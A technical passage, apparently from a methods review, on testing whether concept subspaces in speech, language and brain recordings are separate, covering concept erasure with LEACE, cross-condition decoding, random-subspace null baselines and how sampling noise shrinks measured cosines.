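Naowarat and colleagues ran the same tests on HuBERT, a transformer trained on speech. The concepts were the phone (the speech sound, with 39 classes) and the speaker's identity. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people, then trained and tested the classifiers on speech by 40 other people. Classifiers using the full activation were 87.8% accurate for phones and 79.9% for speakers, compared with 7.8% and 2.7% for always guessing the most common class.

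Phones come close to the ideal. The LEACE subspace for phones gives 82.6% accuracy for phones and 5.7% for speakers, while random directions give 7.5% for speakers. Removing it barely affects speaker accuracy (78.8%). The speaker subspace is harder to interpret:

| Estimator | Speaker, inside | Speaker, after removal | Phone, inside | Phone, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 7.5 | 77.4 | 57.7 | 87.6 |
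| Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 26.2 | 87.6 |
| Discriminant analysis | 48.8 | 63.6 | 11.7 | 87.6 |
| Class means | 18.1 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 87.5 |
| Covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 60.6 | 87.5 |
| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 11.7 | 87.5 |

With the covariance estimator, a classifier identifies the phone from the 40-dimensional speaker subspace 60.6% of the time, compared with 7.8% by guessing. But a random subspace of the same size gives 57.7%, so the speaker subspace has hardly more phone information than a random one. With LEACE's readout of the same span, phone accuracy is only 11.7%, because the decoding weights cancel most of the variation between phones.

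LEACE doesn't fully erase either concept on new data. After removal, speaker accuracy is 54.4%, and phone accuracy is 29.6% even though the 39 phone classes are the same in all three parts of the data. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace on the classifier's own training data, speaker accuracy fell to chance, as the theory predicts, because LEACE guarantees equal class means only on the data used to fit it. In BERT, the shortfall on new data is small for gender (58.6% accuracy against 53.5%), but accuracy rises to 68.5% after BERT is fine-tuned to predict professions.

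More speakers helped somewhat. With 1,172 speakers and the subspace still at 40 dimensions, speaker accuracy rose to 60.9% inside the subspace and fell to 39.7% after removal. Larger subspaces captured more:

| Dimensions | Speaker, inside | Speaker, after removal | Phone, inside | Phone, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 11.0 | 87.6 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 87.4 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 86.0 |
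| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 69.8 | 82.9 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 63.4 |

Naowarat and colleagues interpret the rising phone accuracy inside the subspace as phone information leaking in. But they give no random baseline at these sizes, and since 40 random directions give 57.7%, 500 random directions would probably give more than 69.8%. The last column, which is better evidence, shows that a classifier still identifies phones with 82.9% accuracy after 500 of the 768 dimensions are removed, so most speaker information can be removed with little loss of phone information. Removing nearly all of the speaker information takes 700 dimensions and lowers phone accuracy considerably.

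### Erased overall but readable within each level

Even when LEACE works perfectly, a concept can remain decodable among inputs that share a level of another concept. In the unbalanced version of the tense and number table, the estimated effect of "past" was (2.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (2, 0, 0). Removing the estimated direction orthogonally leaves (0.08, −0.38, 0) of the true effect. Past and present prompts then have the same overall mean, but their means still differ among prompts with the same number.

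He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when two labels are associated. Suppose we want to erase gender but keep the difference between nurses and surgeons. If women and men have the same mean activation within each profession, their overall means differ by

$$(\text{share of nurses among women} - \text{share of nurses among men}) \times (m_{\text{nurse}} - m_{\text{surgeon}})$$

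where $m$ is the mean activation for a profession. This is zero only if the shares are equal or the professions have the same mean. So if the labels are associated, equalising gender both overall and within professions also erases the linear signal for profession.

They found the problem in practice with image embeddings. After LEACE, attributes of faces could still be decoded among faces with the same value of another attribute, in all four vision models they tested. In a set of chest X-rays, a classifier using the erased embeddings predicted the presence of a chest tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although the classifier's result could have suggested that the embeddings contained no further information about it. Their variant of LEACE instead equalises the means within each diagnosis, which leaves the association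 between diagnosis and tube intact.

The conflict disappears in a balanced prompt set because the shares are equal. After LEACE removes the main effect of A, the means for A's levels at a given level of B can differ only because of the interaction between A and B. Of the two kinds of decoding, only cross-condition decoding tests for such interactions.

### Training at one level and testing at another

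*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term cross-condition generalisation performance for a decoder's accuracy in conditions absent from its training data, averaged over the possible choices of training conditions. Monkeys in the study had to release a button for two of four images and keep holding it for the other two. From time to time, the correct responses to all four images reversed without warning, so the monkeys had to infer from experience which of the two contexts they were in.

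Shortly after an image appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions could identify the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder tested on conditions it had not seen performed at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before the image appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions was similarly accurate, and one tested on unseen conditions was still about 80% accurate, so the code for context in that area carried over to new conditions.

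The difference depends on whether context shifts activity in the same direction in each condition. To measure this, Bernardi and colleagues use the parallelism score. For a two-level concept A and two levels of B, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the differences between A's mean activations at each level of B. The score is the cosine

$$\text{PS} = \frac{\delta_1^\top \delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|\,\|\delta_2\|}$$

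With more conditions, the score is the average over pairs of differences. The monkey experiment had no natural way to pair the conditions, so the reported score was the maximum over all possible pairings. A factorial prompt set defines the pairs in advance ("they walked" goes with "they walk"), which avoids the upward bias of taking a maximum.

The score is closely related to the interaction. Let $g$ be the average of the two differences, which comes from A's main effect, and let $h$ be half the difference between them, which comes from the interaction. Then $\delta_1 = g + h$ and $\delta_2 = g - h$. If they have the same length, the score is

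$$\text{PS} = \frac{\|g\|^2 - \|h\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|h\|^2}$$

In the toy table, the tense difference is (4, 0, 2) for plural prompts and (4, 0, −2) for singular ones. So $g$ is (4, 0, 0), $h$ is (0, 0, 2), and the score is $(16-4)/(16+4) = 0.6$.

A positive score doesn't guarantee accurate cross-condition decoding. Suppose a decoder learns tense from the plural prompts, using the difference (4, 0, 2) as its weights. It outputs 36 for "past plural" and 16 for "present plural", so its threshold is halfway between them, at 26. For the singular prompts, it outputs 24 for past and 12 for present. Both are below the threshold, so it labels both as present and its accuracy is 50%.

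The decoder still scores past prompts above present ones, so the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen past prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen present one) is 1. Accuracy is low because number also shifts activations along the tense direction, and a decoder trained only on plural prompts cannot learn to cancel that shift. Low cross-condition accuracy can therefore result from either an interaction between the two effects or an overlap between them. A constant shift does not change AUROC within each test condition, so reporting AUROC alongside accuracy helps distinguish the two causes.

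### An effect that reverses

The extreme case is an effect of A that changes sign with B. Suppose the activations have two entries:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| A2 | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |

At B1, A1 is at +2 and A2 is at −2 on the first axis, so a decoder trained at B1 separates them perfectly. A decoder trained at B2 also separates them perfectly at B2. But the decoder trained at B1 misclassifies every prompt at B2, and the parallelism score is −1.

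Both levels of A have a mean of (0, 0), so A has no main effect. In real data, its estimated effect vectors would consist only of sampling noise, and the subspace they span would probably be nearly orthogonal to B's. The code for A depends entirely on B, but principal angles alone would suggest that the two concepts are well separated. LEACE would remove nothing, because the covariance between the activations and A's labels is zero. A logistic regression on all four combinations would also do no better than chance, although a hand-picked line that isolates one combination would classify three of the four correctly.

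Similarly, Bürger and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth is Universal* that a direction separating true from false affirmative statements in language-model activations fails to separate negated ones. They explain this with two directions. Along the general direction, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation, while along the polarity-sensitive direction, negation swaps the sides of true and false statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes the two directions as the sum and the difference of the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. In factorial terms, they are the main effect of truth and its interaction with negation.

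A decoder that uses the mean difference for affirmative statements separates negated ones by $\|g\|^2 - \|h\|^2$, so it reverses if the interaction is larger than the main effect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports such a reversal in layers 4 to 10. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on other affirmative facts, but their AUROC on negated facts was about 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe generalised well. Chance is an AUROC of 0.5, so a value near 0 shows that the information is present with its sign reversed. Averaging over conditions can hide this, because scores of 100% and 0% average to 50%.

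### Context codes in Llama and Qwen

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapts the monkeys' task to text. Zeng and Wang gave eleven Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a history of nonsense words, left or right responses and rewards, and had them predict the next correct response. As in the original task, the context switched between two options without warning, and each switch reversed all the correct responses. A session counted as showing inference if, after one error, the model's accuracy on the next word was above chance before it had received any feedback on that word in the new context.

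They then trained decoders to identify the context with one pair of words and tested them with another pair. They also did the reverse, training decoders to identify the word in one context and testing them in the other:

| | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Context: ordinary decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Context: cross-condition decoding | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context: parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |
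| Word: ordinary decoding | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word: cross-condition decoding | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word: parallelism score | 0.954 | 0.966 |

The code for the word hardly depended on context. Context decoders also worked on new words with little loss of accuracy, although the parallelism score for context was only 0.495. By the formula for two conditions, this means the main effect accounts for about 75% of the energy in the context differences, which was evidently enough for a decoder. Noise in the estimated means lowers the score, so the true share may be higher.

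All three context measures were higher in sessions with inference. But larger models had more of these sessions, and their context codes were easier to decode, so model size may explain part of the difference. Comparing the same models before and after fine-tuning on the task holds size constant. Averaged over layers, ordinary decoding accuracy for context rose from 0.750 to 0.869, and cross-condition accuracy rose from 0.591 to 0.666. The context code became more general, but the gap between the two accuracies widened from 0.16 to 0.20, so much of the newly decodable information was specific to particular conditions.

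### Controls

A label permutation estimates the accuracy the whole procedure would reach with no real signal. The researcher shuffles A's labels within each level of B, which preserves the balance of the design, and repeats every step, including the choice of layer. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the truth direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 at the best layer. With permuted labels, the mean AUROC was 0.588 and the 95th percentile 0.664. Picking the best layer is probably why the mean was above 0.5, and a comparison with 0.5 would have overstated the evidence.

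Shuffling the labels is too weak a control for cross-condition decoding, because it removes all information about A. With only a few conditions, the difference vectors for A in two conditions can easily have a somewhat positive cosine by chance, and with enough prompts the resulting accuracy will be significantly higher than with shuffled labels. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compare cross-condition accuracy with a geometric null model, which keeps each condition's cloud of points but moves the clouds to random positions. A may still be perfectly decodable in this model, but a decoder trained on some conditions has no systematic tendency to work on the others.

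The essential control for cross-concept decoding is a set of random subspaces with the same dimension as A's. Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, used this control in a simulated neural network with two input signals. They projected the network's activity onto the subspace for one signal and applied the decoder for the other. The decoder performed much better than it did after projection onto random subspaces, so the two subspaces overlapped. Yet a decoder trained on one signal failed to predict the other. Two signals can share a subspace but use different codes within it, so a decoder's failure to transfer is not evidence that the subspaces are separate.

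Holding out whole prompt templates guards against classifiers that learn the wording. If every past-tense prompt in one template begins with "Yesterday", and prompts from that template appear in both the training and the test data, a classifier can succeed by detecting that word. The choice of split can matter a lot. In the HuBERT speaker results, erasure looked perfect for the speakers used to fit it but left 54.4% accuracy for new ones. Cross-condition tests also need to control the content. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negations of the same facts, which changes the syntax but not the knowledge involved.

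Stricter splits, such as held-out templates, lower a classifier's accuracy. This makes it harder to show a stable code in cross-condition decoding but easier to show separation in cross-concept decoding. A poorly trained classifier would make every pair of concepts look separate. The accuracy for concept B from the full activation, measured on the same split, shows whether the classifier could have decoded B at all.

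## How much overlap arises by chance

A classifier could predict gender from 28 random directions in BERT almost as well as from the full activation, so the accuracies for concept subspaces meant little without that baseline. Angles and overlap scores also need a baseline, and its value depends on the distribution of the random subspaces. The isotropic null samples every direction in activation space with equal probability, while the covariance-matched null samples directions more often if activations vary more along them. In a large language model, their chance levels can differ by a factor of 200.

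### Random directions in a wide space

The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can assume the first lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$. Because the cosine has mean zero, this average is its variance. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.0156, and 95% of random pairs are within 1.8 degrees of a right angle.

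For subspaces, let B be a uniformly random subspace with $q$ dimensions. The average of its projection matrix $P_B$ over many draws can't favour any direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity. Its trace is $q$, so the average is $(q/d)\,I$. For any fixed subspace A with $p$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{tr}(P_A P_B) = \frac{q}{d}\,\text{tr}(P_A) = \frac{pq}{d} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\text{overlap}] = \frac{\max(p, q)}{d}$$

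The same argument works with any other fixed matrix in place of $P_A$. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use it to judge how much of a model's training gradient falls inside a concept subspace. If the fixed matrix is the covariance of B's effect vectors, the argument shows that the chance level of projection leakage into A is $p/d$, however uneven B's effects are.

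The largest cosine is harder to derive. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, found the distribution of the principal angles in the limit where $p$, $q$ and $d$ all grow in proportion. With $\alpha = p/d$ and $\beta = q/d$, the upper end of the range of squared cosines is

$$\varphi_+ = \alpha + \beta - 2\alpha\beta + 2\sqrt{\alpha\beta(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}$$

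When both subspaces are small beside the space, this is close to $(\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{\beta})^2$, so the largest cosine is roughly $(\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{q})/\sqrt{d}$. Some values are:

| Subspaces | $d$ | Expected overlap | Largest cosine | First angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 dimensions | 4,096 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 86° |
| 6 and 11 dimensions (weekdays and months) | 4,096 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 85° |
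| 64 and 64 dimensions (attention heads in GPT-2 small) | 768 | 0.083 | 0.55 | 56° |

The formula is only rough for small subspaces. When each subspace has four dimensions, the largest cosine averages closer to 0.05, and 0.06 is near the top of its usual range. The last row shows that summaries based on the closest pair of directions can mislead, since even two unrelated attention heads would be expected to have a pair of directions only 56 degrees apart. Their expected projection kernel is $64 \cdot 64/768 = 5.3$.

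*On the largest principal angle between random subspaces* (Absil, Edelman and Koev, 2006) gives the exact distribution of the principal angles between two random subspaces of the same dimension. Their squared cosines are the eigenvalues of a random matrix with a multivariate beta distribution, whose mean is $p/d$ times the identity. This confirms the expected overlap. The paper's main theorem concerns the largest angle, which has the smallest cosine. For two four-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, that angle is usually within half a degree of 90.

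Two random planes in four dimensions have an expected overlap score of 0.5. Under the exact distribution, only about 2% of random pairs score as low as the worked pair's 0.125, so those two planes are unusually close to orthogonal for a space that small. In 4,096 dimensions, the same score would be 256 times the score expected by chance.

In a wide model, two random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. An angle of 88 degrees between two concept directions is typical of random vectors, so on its own it is evidence only about the model's width. Chance overlap is so close to zero that no pair of concepts can fall far below it. Comparing two concepts with the isotropic null can therefore show that they are more aligned than random directions, but in practice it can't show that the model keeps them apart.

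### Activations fill the space unevenly

Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the isotropic null is not a fair description of unrelated concepts. This unevenness is called anisotropy. The word is also used for a slightly different property, the tendency of activations to sit in a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts have activations with high cosine similarity.

A shared mean is enough to make activations lie in a cone. If the squared length of the mean is nine times the total variance around it, two unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.9. Effect vectors are differences from the grand mean, so they exclude the shared mean but are still affected by uneven variance around it.

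The causes of anisotropy are disputed. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations based on token frequency, the gradients of rare tokens, the use of the same vectors for input and output, and the attention mechanism. It also notes that some earlier conclusions depended on unreliable measures of isotropy. In the paper's experiments, directions derived from a model's activations captured more of the training gradient than an equal number of directions perpendicular to them, which supports the view that training amplifies directions the activations already favour.

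In some models, a few very large coordinates account for most of the unevenness. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama 3 8B and OLMo grow gradually and reach only 30 to 40 in the final layers. In models with very large values in the middle layers, just one or two principal components account for 50% to 90% of the variance there, while it takes hundreds in models with gradual growth.

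These outliers are hard to get rid of. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. During training, the usual outlier still formed inside that channel, in a fixed dimension and at the first token of the text. This one outlier may account for most of the variance in a covariance matrix computed over all tokens, while the variance may be spread much more evenly in a matrix computed over the last tokens of the prompts. The null baseline should therefore use the same token positions as the concept subspaces.

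The participation ratio condenses the unevenness into one number. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activation covariance $C$, it is

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{\text{tr}(C)^2}{\text{tr}(C^2)}$$

The second form, used below, also appears in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025). $R$ equals $d$ if activations vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary along a single line. $R$ can be low even when activations vary in every direction. For example, if one direction has 22% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, $R$ is about 20.

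*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports $R$ for models the size of GPT-2 small, which have 768 dimensions. $R$ was as low as about ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last layer. Wider models don't necessarily have higher values. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports participation ratios for two kinds of residual-stream subspace in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and the ratios did not rise with model width.

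### From the participation ratio to a chance level

Suppose two unrelated concepts have effect vectors $u$ and $v$, which we draw independently from a distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$. Averaging first over $v$ and then over $u$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,(u^\top v)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(u^\top C\, u) = \text{tr}(C^2)$$

The expected squared length of each vector is $\text{tr}(C)$. Dividing by the two squared lengths turns the squared inner product into a squared cosine, so

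$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{\text{tr}(C^2)}{\text{tr}(C)^2} = \frac{1}{R}$$

For $R = 20$, the chance level is 0.05, which corresponds to a typical angle of 77 degrees. If the activations were isotropic with $d = 4096$, the chance level would be 0.00024, about 200 times smaller.

The $1/R$ formula is approximate because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. For normally distributed vectors, it is exact if $R$ directions share the variance equally, and too high if one direction dominates. With 90% of the variance in one direction and the rest spread thinly over many others, the formula gives 0.81, but the true average for normally distributed vectors is only about 0.45. For a real covariance matrix, drawing a few thousand random pairs is safer than relying on $1/R$.

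Chance overlap rises only if both concepts tend to lie along the same directions. If one follows the covariance and the other is uniformly random, the expected squared cosine is still $1/d$, by the argument above for a fixed matrix.

For larger subspaces, the simplest case is when activations vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others. Two random four-dimensional subspaces then lie in a 20-dimensional space, whatever the model's width. Their expected overlap is 4/20, or 0.2, and the formula for the largest cosine gives 0.8. When activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, these values were 0.001 and 0.06.

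Measured cosines in Llama spread more widely than the isotropic null predicts, though by less than in these examples. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examined the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream and found that they cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions to different tokens, which should be unrelated, had a standard deviation of 0.0327. This is about twice the isotropic value, and is what we would expect in an isotropic space of about 940 dimensions. The paper treats cosines below −0.1 as a sign that one layer corrects another. This cut-off is 3 standard deviations from zero by the measured spread, but more than 6 by the isotropic formula.

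The participation ratio also changes how to read some earlier results. Houghton and colleagues compared the leakage of word effects into the class direction, 0.003 to 0.007, with the isotropic $1/d$. Unrelated directions would show that much leakage if the participation ratio were between about 140 and 330, and if the ratio doesn't rise with width, the leakage wouldn't fall as $1/d$ does. Their figures are therefore compatible with a class direction that has no special relation to the words. Kobak and colleagues also used an isotropic threshold, so some of the 38 pairs of encoding axes they found to be significantly non-orthogonal may be so only because neural activity has uneven variance.

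Comparisons between layers have the same problem. In Oskin's models, $1/R$ falls from about 0.1 in the middle layers to 0.014 or less at the end. The overlap between two unrelated concepts could therefore drop sevenfold with depth, and a plot of overlap by layer would seem to show the model gradually separating them.

This null applies to encoding directions, and probe weights need a separate one. If effect vectors and activations both have covariance $C$, the matching least-squares weights have covariance $C^{-1}$, so two unrelated probes are most likely to align in the directions where activations vary least.

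### Sampling subspaces from the covariance

Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, used a covariance-matched null to test whether neural activity while a monkey prepares a reach occupies a separate subspace from activity during the reach. Two monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for it. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other.

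They computed principal components separately for the two stages and kept the top ten of each. If $D_{\text{move}}$ holds the ten movement components and $C_{\text{prep}}$ is the covariance of the preparatory activity, their alignment index, the normalised relative of projection leakage mentioned earlier, is

$$A = \frac{\text{tr}(D_{\text{move}}^\top\, C_{\text{prep}}\, D_{\text{move}})}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sigma_i(C_{\text{prep}})}$$

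where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $C_{\text{prep}}$ in descending order. The denominator is the most preparatory variance that any ten dimensions could capture, so the index runs from 0 to 1.

The index was close to zero in both monkeys. To test whether this was less than chance, the researchers estimated the covariance $C$ of the neural activity over the whole task and used it to draw 10,000 samples of random subspaces. One can draw such a subspace by taking ten normally distributed vectors with covariance $C$ and computing an orthonormal basis for their span. The random subspaces had a higher alignment index than the real ones ($p < 0.001$), so the preparatory and movement dimensions were closer to orthogonal than random dimensions from the space that the activity occupied.

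With this null, the real overlap can fall well below chance because the random subspaces are confined to the directions that the neurons use. Imagine that preparation and movement each had ten dimensions of their own, with equal variance in all twenty. Random ten-dimensional subspaces of those twenty dimensions would overlap by 10/20, or 0.5, on average, while the real overlap would be 0. Under the isotropic null, ten random dimensions out of 127 would capture only 8% of the variance on average, so an overlap of 0 would be much closer to chance.

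Elsayed and colleagues also simulated four published models of the motor cortex. All four had higher alignment than the neurons, even though three had been built to keep preparatory activity from moving the muscles. So the task alone did not guarantee the near-orthogonality in the recordings.

Yet activity in the two subspaces was strongly related. A linear map from a monkey's neural state in the preparatory subspace just before the signal predicted its state in the movement subspace during the reach, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 in one animal and 0.97 in the other. Activity had passed from one subspace to the other. Later layers of a language model could in principle also pass activity between two concept subspaces that are orthogonal at one layer.

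Claims that two subspaces are similar also need to be tested against a null. In *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020) extracted two subspaces from recordings of 226 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and compared each with a working-memory subspace they had identified earlier. Only one was significantly closer to it than chance, as measured by principal angles. An isotropic null can overstate the evidence for similarity, because uneven variance alone can bring two subspaces closer together than uniformly random ones.

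### Keeping the spectrum and shuffling the directions

A matched-spectrum randomisation keeps a covariance matrix's eigenvalues (its spectrum) and replaces its eigenvectors with random directions. If a result still holds after this, it depended only on how unevenly the variance is spread, not on which directions have the most.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, applied this test to the causal inner product, which uses the covariance of the vocabulary vectors. They had expected it to help move concepts between languages. They took a concept's direction in one language, whitened the space, rotated it to match the whitened space of a second language, and undid the whitening there. They then compared the result with the concept's actual direction in the second language. They did this for 17 models and four language pairs, or 68 combinations. The baseline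 was the same rotation without whitening.

Whitening with the real matrices beat the baseline in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the randomised ones did so in 51.0%. The average gains in cosine similarity were 0.0009 and 0.0010, which did not differ significantly ($p = 0.95$). This contradicts the expectation that the directions picked out by the causal inner product would make concepts easier to transfer between languages.

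In Acharya and colleagues' experiment, real and randomised whitening each beat no whitening only about half the time, so whitening had hardly any benefit. They conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions, whatever those directions mean. One possible reason the benefit was so small is that they added a constant of 0.1 to every eigenvalue for stability. If most eigenvalues are much smaller than that, adding it makes the matrix nearly isotropic, and both kinds of whitening would change very little. The matrix also isn't quite a covariance, because they did not subtract the mean vocabulary vector. The experiment doesn't test whether concepts that can vary freely, such as gender and language, are orthogonal under the causal inner product. Comparing whitened cosines under the real matrix with those under randomised ones could test that directly.

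Acharya and colleagues also measured where 27 concept directions from the final layer lie relative to the spectrum, which bears on the covariance-matched null. Starting with the directions of highest variance, they needed enough to hold 92.6% of the vocabulary variance, on average, to capture half of a concept vector's energy, compared with 75.8% for random vectors. So concept directions tend to lie away from the directions of highest variance. Subtracting the activations for paired words could cause this by cancelling whatever the words have in common, but probes and the features of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts) showed a similar tendency.

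The paper counts all 17 models as examples because a second measure is negative in every one. That measure is also negative for random vectors in the nine Qwen models for which the paper lists it, so zero is the wrong baseline. In the comparison with random vectors, 14 models show the tendency, two small Llama models do not, and OLMoE shows the opposite.

Differences between the vocabulary vectors themselves showed the opposite pattern. Differences that expressed a concept, such as male versus female, leaned towards high-variance directions, while 1,000 differences between random pairs of tokens leaned slightly away from them. The same concept can therefore be typical of random draws that match the covariance in one space but atypical in another.

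### What each null holds fixed

| Null | Held fixed | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | The dimensions of both subspaces and of the whole space | The subspaces, with all directions equally likely |
| Covariance-matched | The same dimensions, and the variance of activations along every direction | The subspaces, with high-variance directions more likely |
| Matched-spectrum | The concept vectors and the list of eigenvalues | The directions to which the eigenvalues belong |

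The choice between the isotropic and covariance-matched nulls can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two concepts, each with two levels, have effect vectors with a cosine of 0.1 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, where one direction holds 22% of the activation variance and the others share the rest equally. Under the isotropic null, a cosine of 0.1 is more than 6 standard deviations from zero, so the concepts look clearly aligned. Under the covariance-matched null, about half of all random pairs have a larger absolute cosine, so the concepts look no more aligned than two unrelated ones.

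Removing the dominant direction from both the effect vectors and the covariance helps show which reading is better. The standard deviation of a chance cosine then returns to about 0.016. If each effect vector had 10% of its energy along the dominant direction, with the same sign, that direction alone accounted for the cosine of 0.1, which now drops to zero. In that case, the two concepts overlapped only in something that affects most activations. If neither effect vector had a component along the dominant direction, the cosine stays at 0.1 and is now well above chance under both nulls, so the concepts share something more specific.

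Removing dominant directions can also remove part of a concept. Acharya and colleagues ranked directions by vocabulary variance, then trained part-of-speech classifiers on the top tenth and on the bottom tenth. On English text, the top tenth gave higher accuracy in six of eight models, for example 62.8% against 57.6% in Llama 3.2 3B. For grammatical concepts such as tense and number, removing the dominant directions may therefore discard part of what the researcher wants to measure. It's best to report the overlap before and after removal, with a null for each.

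Centring affects the null even more. In the earlier cone example, the squared length of the mean was nine times the total variance. If a researcher computes $C$ without subtracting the mean, the mean direction accounts for 90% of the energy. Random vectors sampled using $C$ then tend to lie near this direction, which makes the chance level many times too high. Effect vectors have the mean removed by construction, so almost any two concepts would appear significantly separate. Elsayed and colleagues subtracted the average over all reach directions at each moment before computing either the components or the null, so that a signal common to all reaches could not affect the comparison.

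Even with correct centring, the covariance-matched null can make concepts look more separate than they are. Under this null, unrelated concepts tend to lie along high-variance directions. If concepts generally avoid those directions, as in most of the models Acharya and colleagues studied, two unrelated concepts will overlap less than the null predicts. In the example with one dominant direction, two random vectors perpendicular to it have a typical cosine of 0.016, well below that of most pairs drawn from the covariance, even though the two vectors are chosen independently. The evidence that concepts avoid high-variance directions comes from the vocabulary's spectrum, not the covariance of activations, so the strength of this bias in the middle layers is uncertain.

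Effect vectors of many other concepts, estimated in the same way and at the same layer, would give a better-matched covariance. Those concepts can also serve directly as the baseline, without sampling. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) does this when it compares categories of unsafe text with unrelated harmless ones.

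## How sampling noise distorts measured overlap

The null baselines give the overlap expected between unrelated concepts when their subspaces are known exactly. Researchers estimate each subspace from a limited number of prompts, so sampling error changes the measured overlap. It usually pulls cosines towards zero, so a small or noisy prompt set can make overlapping concepts look separate. When activations vary more in some directions than in others, sampling error can also create apparent overlap between concepts that have none.

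### Reliability and attenuation

Let $a$ be the true difference between the mean activations at a concept's two levels. The estimate is $\hat{a} = a + e$, where the error $e$ has mean zero. Suppose there are $n$ prompts, half at each level, and each of the $d$ activation entries has independent noise with variance 1. Each level's mean averages $n/2$ prompts, so its error variance is $2/n$ per entry. The variances of the two means add, so $e$ has variance $4/n$ per entry and an expected squared length of $4d/n$.

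The squared length of $\hat{a}$ is therefore $\|a\|^2 + 4d/n$ on average. Reliability is the share of this that comes from the true effect:

$$r = \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + 4d/n}$$

Now take a second concept with the estimate $\hat{b} = b + f$. The inner product of the two estimates is

$$\hat{a}^\top\hat{b} = a^\top b + a^\top f + e^\top b + e^\top f$$

If the errors of the two concepts are uncorrelated, the last three terms average zero, so noise leaves the inner product unchanged on average. But it makes both vectors longer, and the cosine divides by their lengths. With independent noise in thousands of dimensions, those lengths hardly vary from sample to sample, so

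$$\cos(\hat{a}, \hat{b}) \approx \cos(a, b)\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

This is the attenuation formula. For a two-level concept with a squared effect size of 4, 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the error energy is $4 \cdot 4096/1000$, or about 16.4. That is about four times the energy of the effect, so the reliability is $4/20.4$, or about 0.20. If a second researcher repeated the experiment with 1,000 new prompts, the two estimates of the direction would have a cosine of about 0.20, an angle of 79 degrees.

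A cosine of 0.20 is still more than 12 standard deviations above the isotropic chance level, so it would be easy to detect that the two estimates are related. The danger is in reading the angle at face value. The table shows what happens to two concepts whose true directions are 60 degrees apart, if both have a squared effect size of 4:

| Prompts | Error energy | Reliability | Expected cosine | Apparent angle |
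|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 84° |
| 4,000 | 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 76° |
| 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 65° |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 61° |

Sampling noise shrinks squared measures more than unsquared ones because the attenuation factor is squared too. With 1,000 prompts, the overlap score of these two concepts falls from 0.25 to $0.25 \cdot 0.20^2$, or about 0.01.
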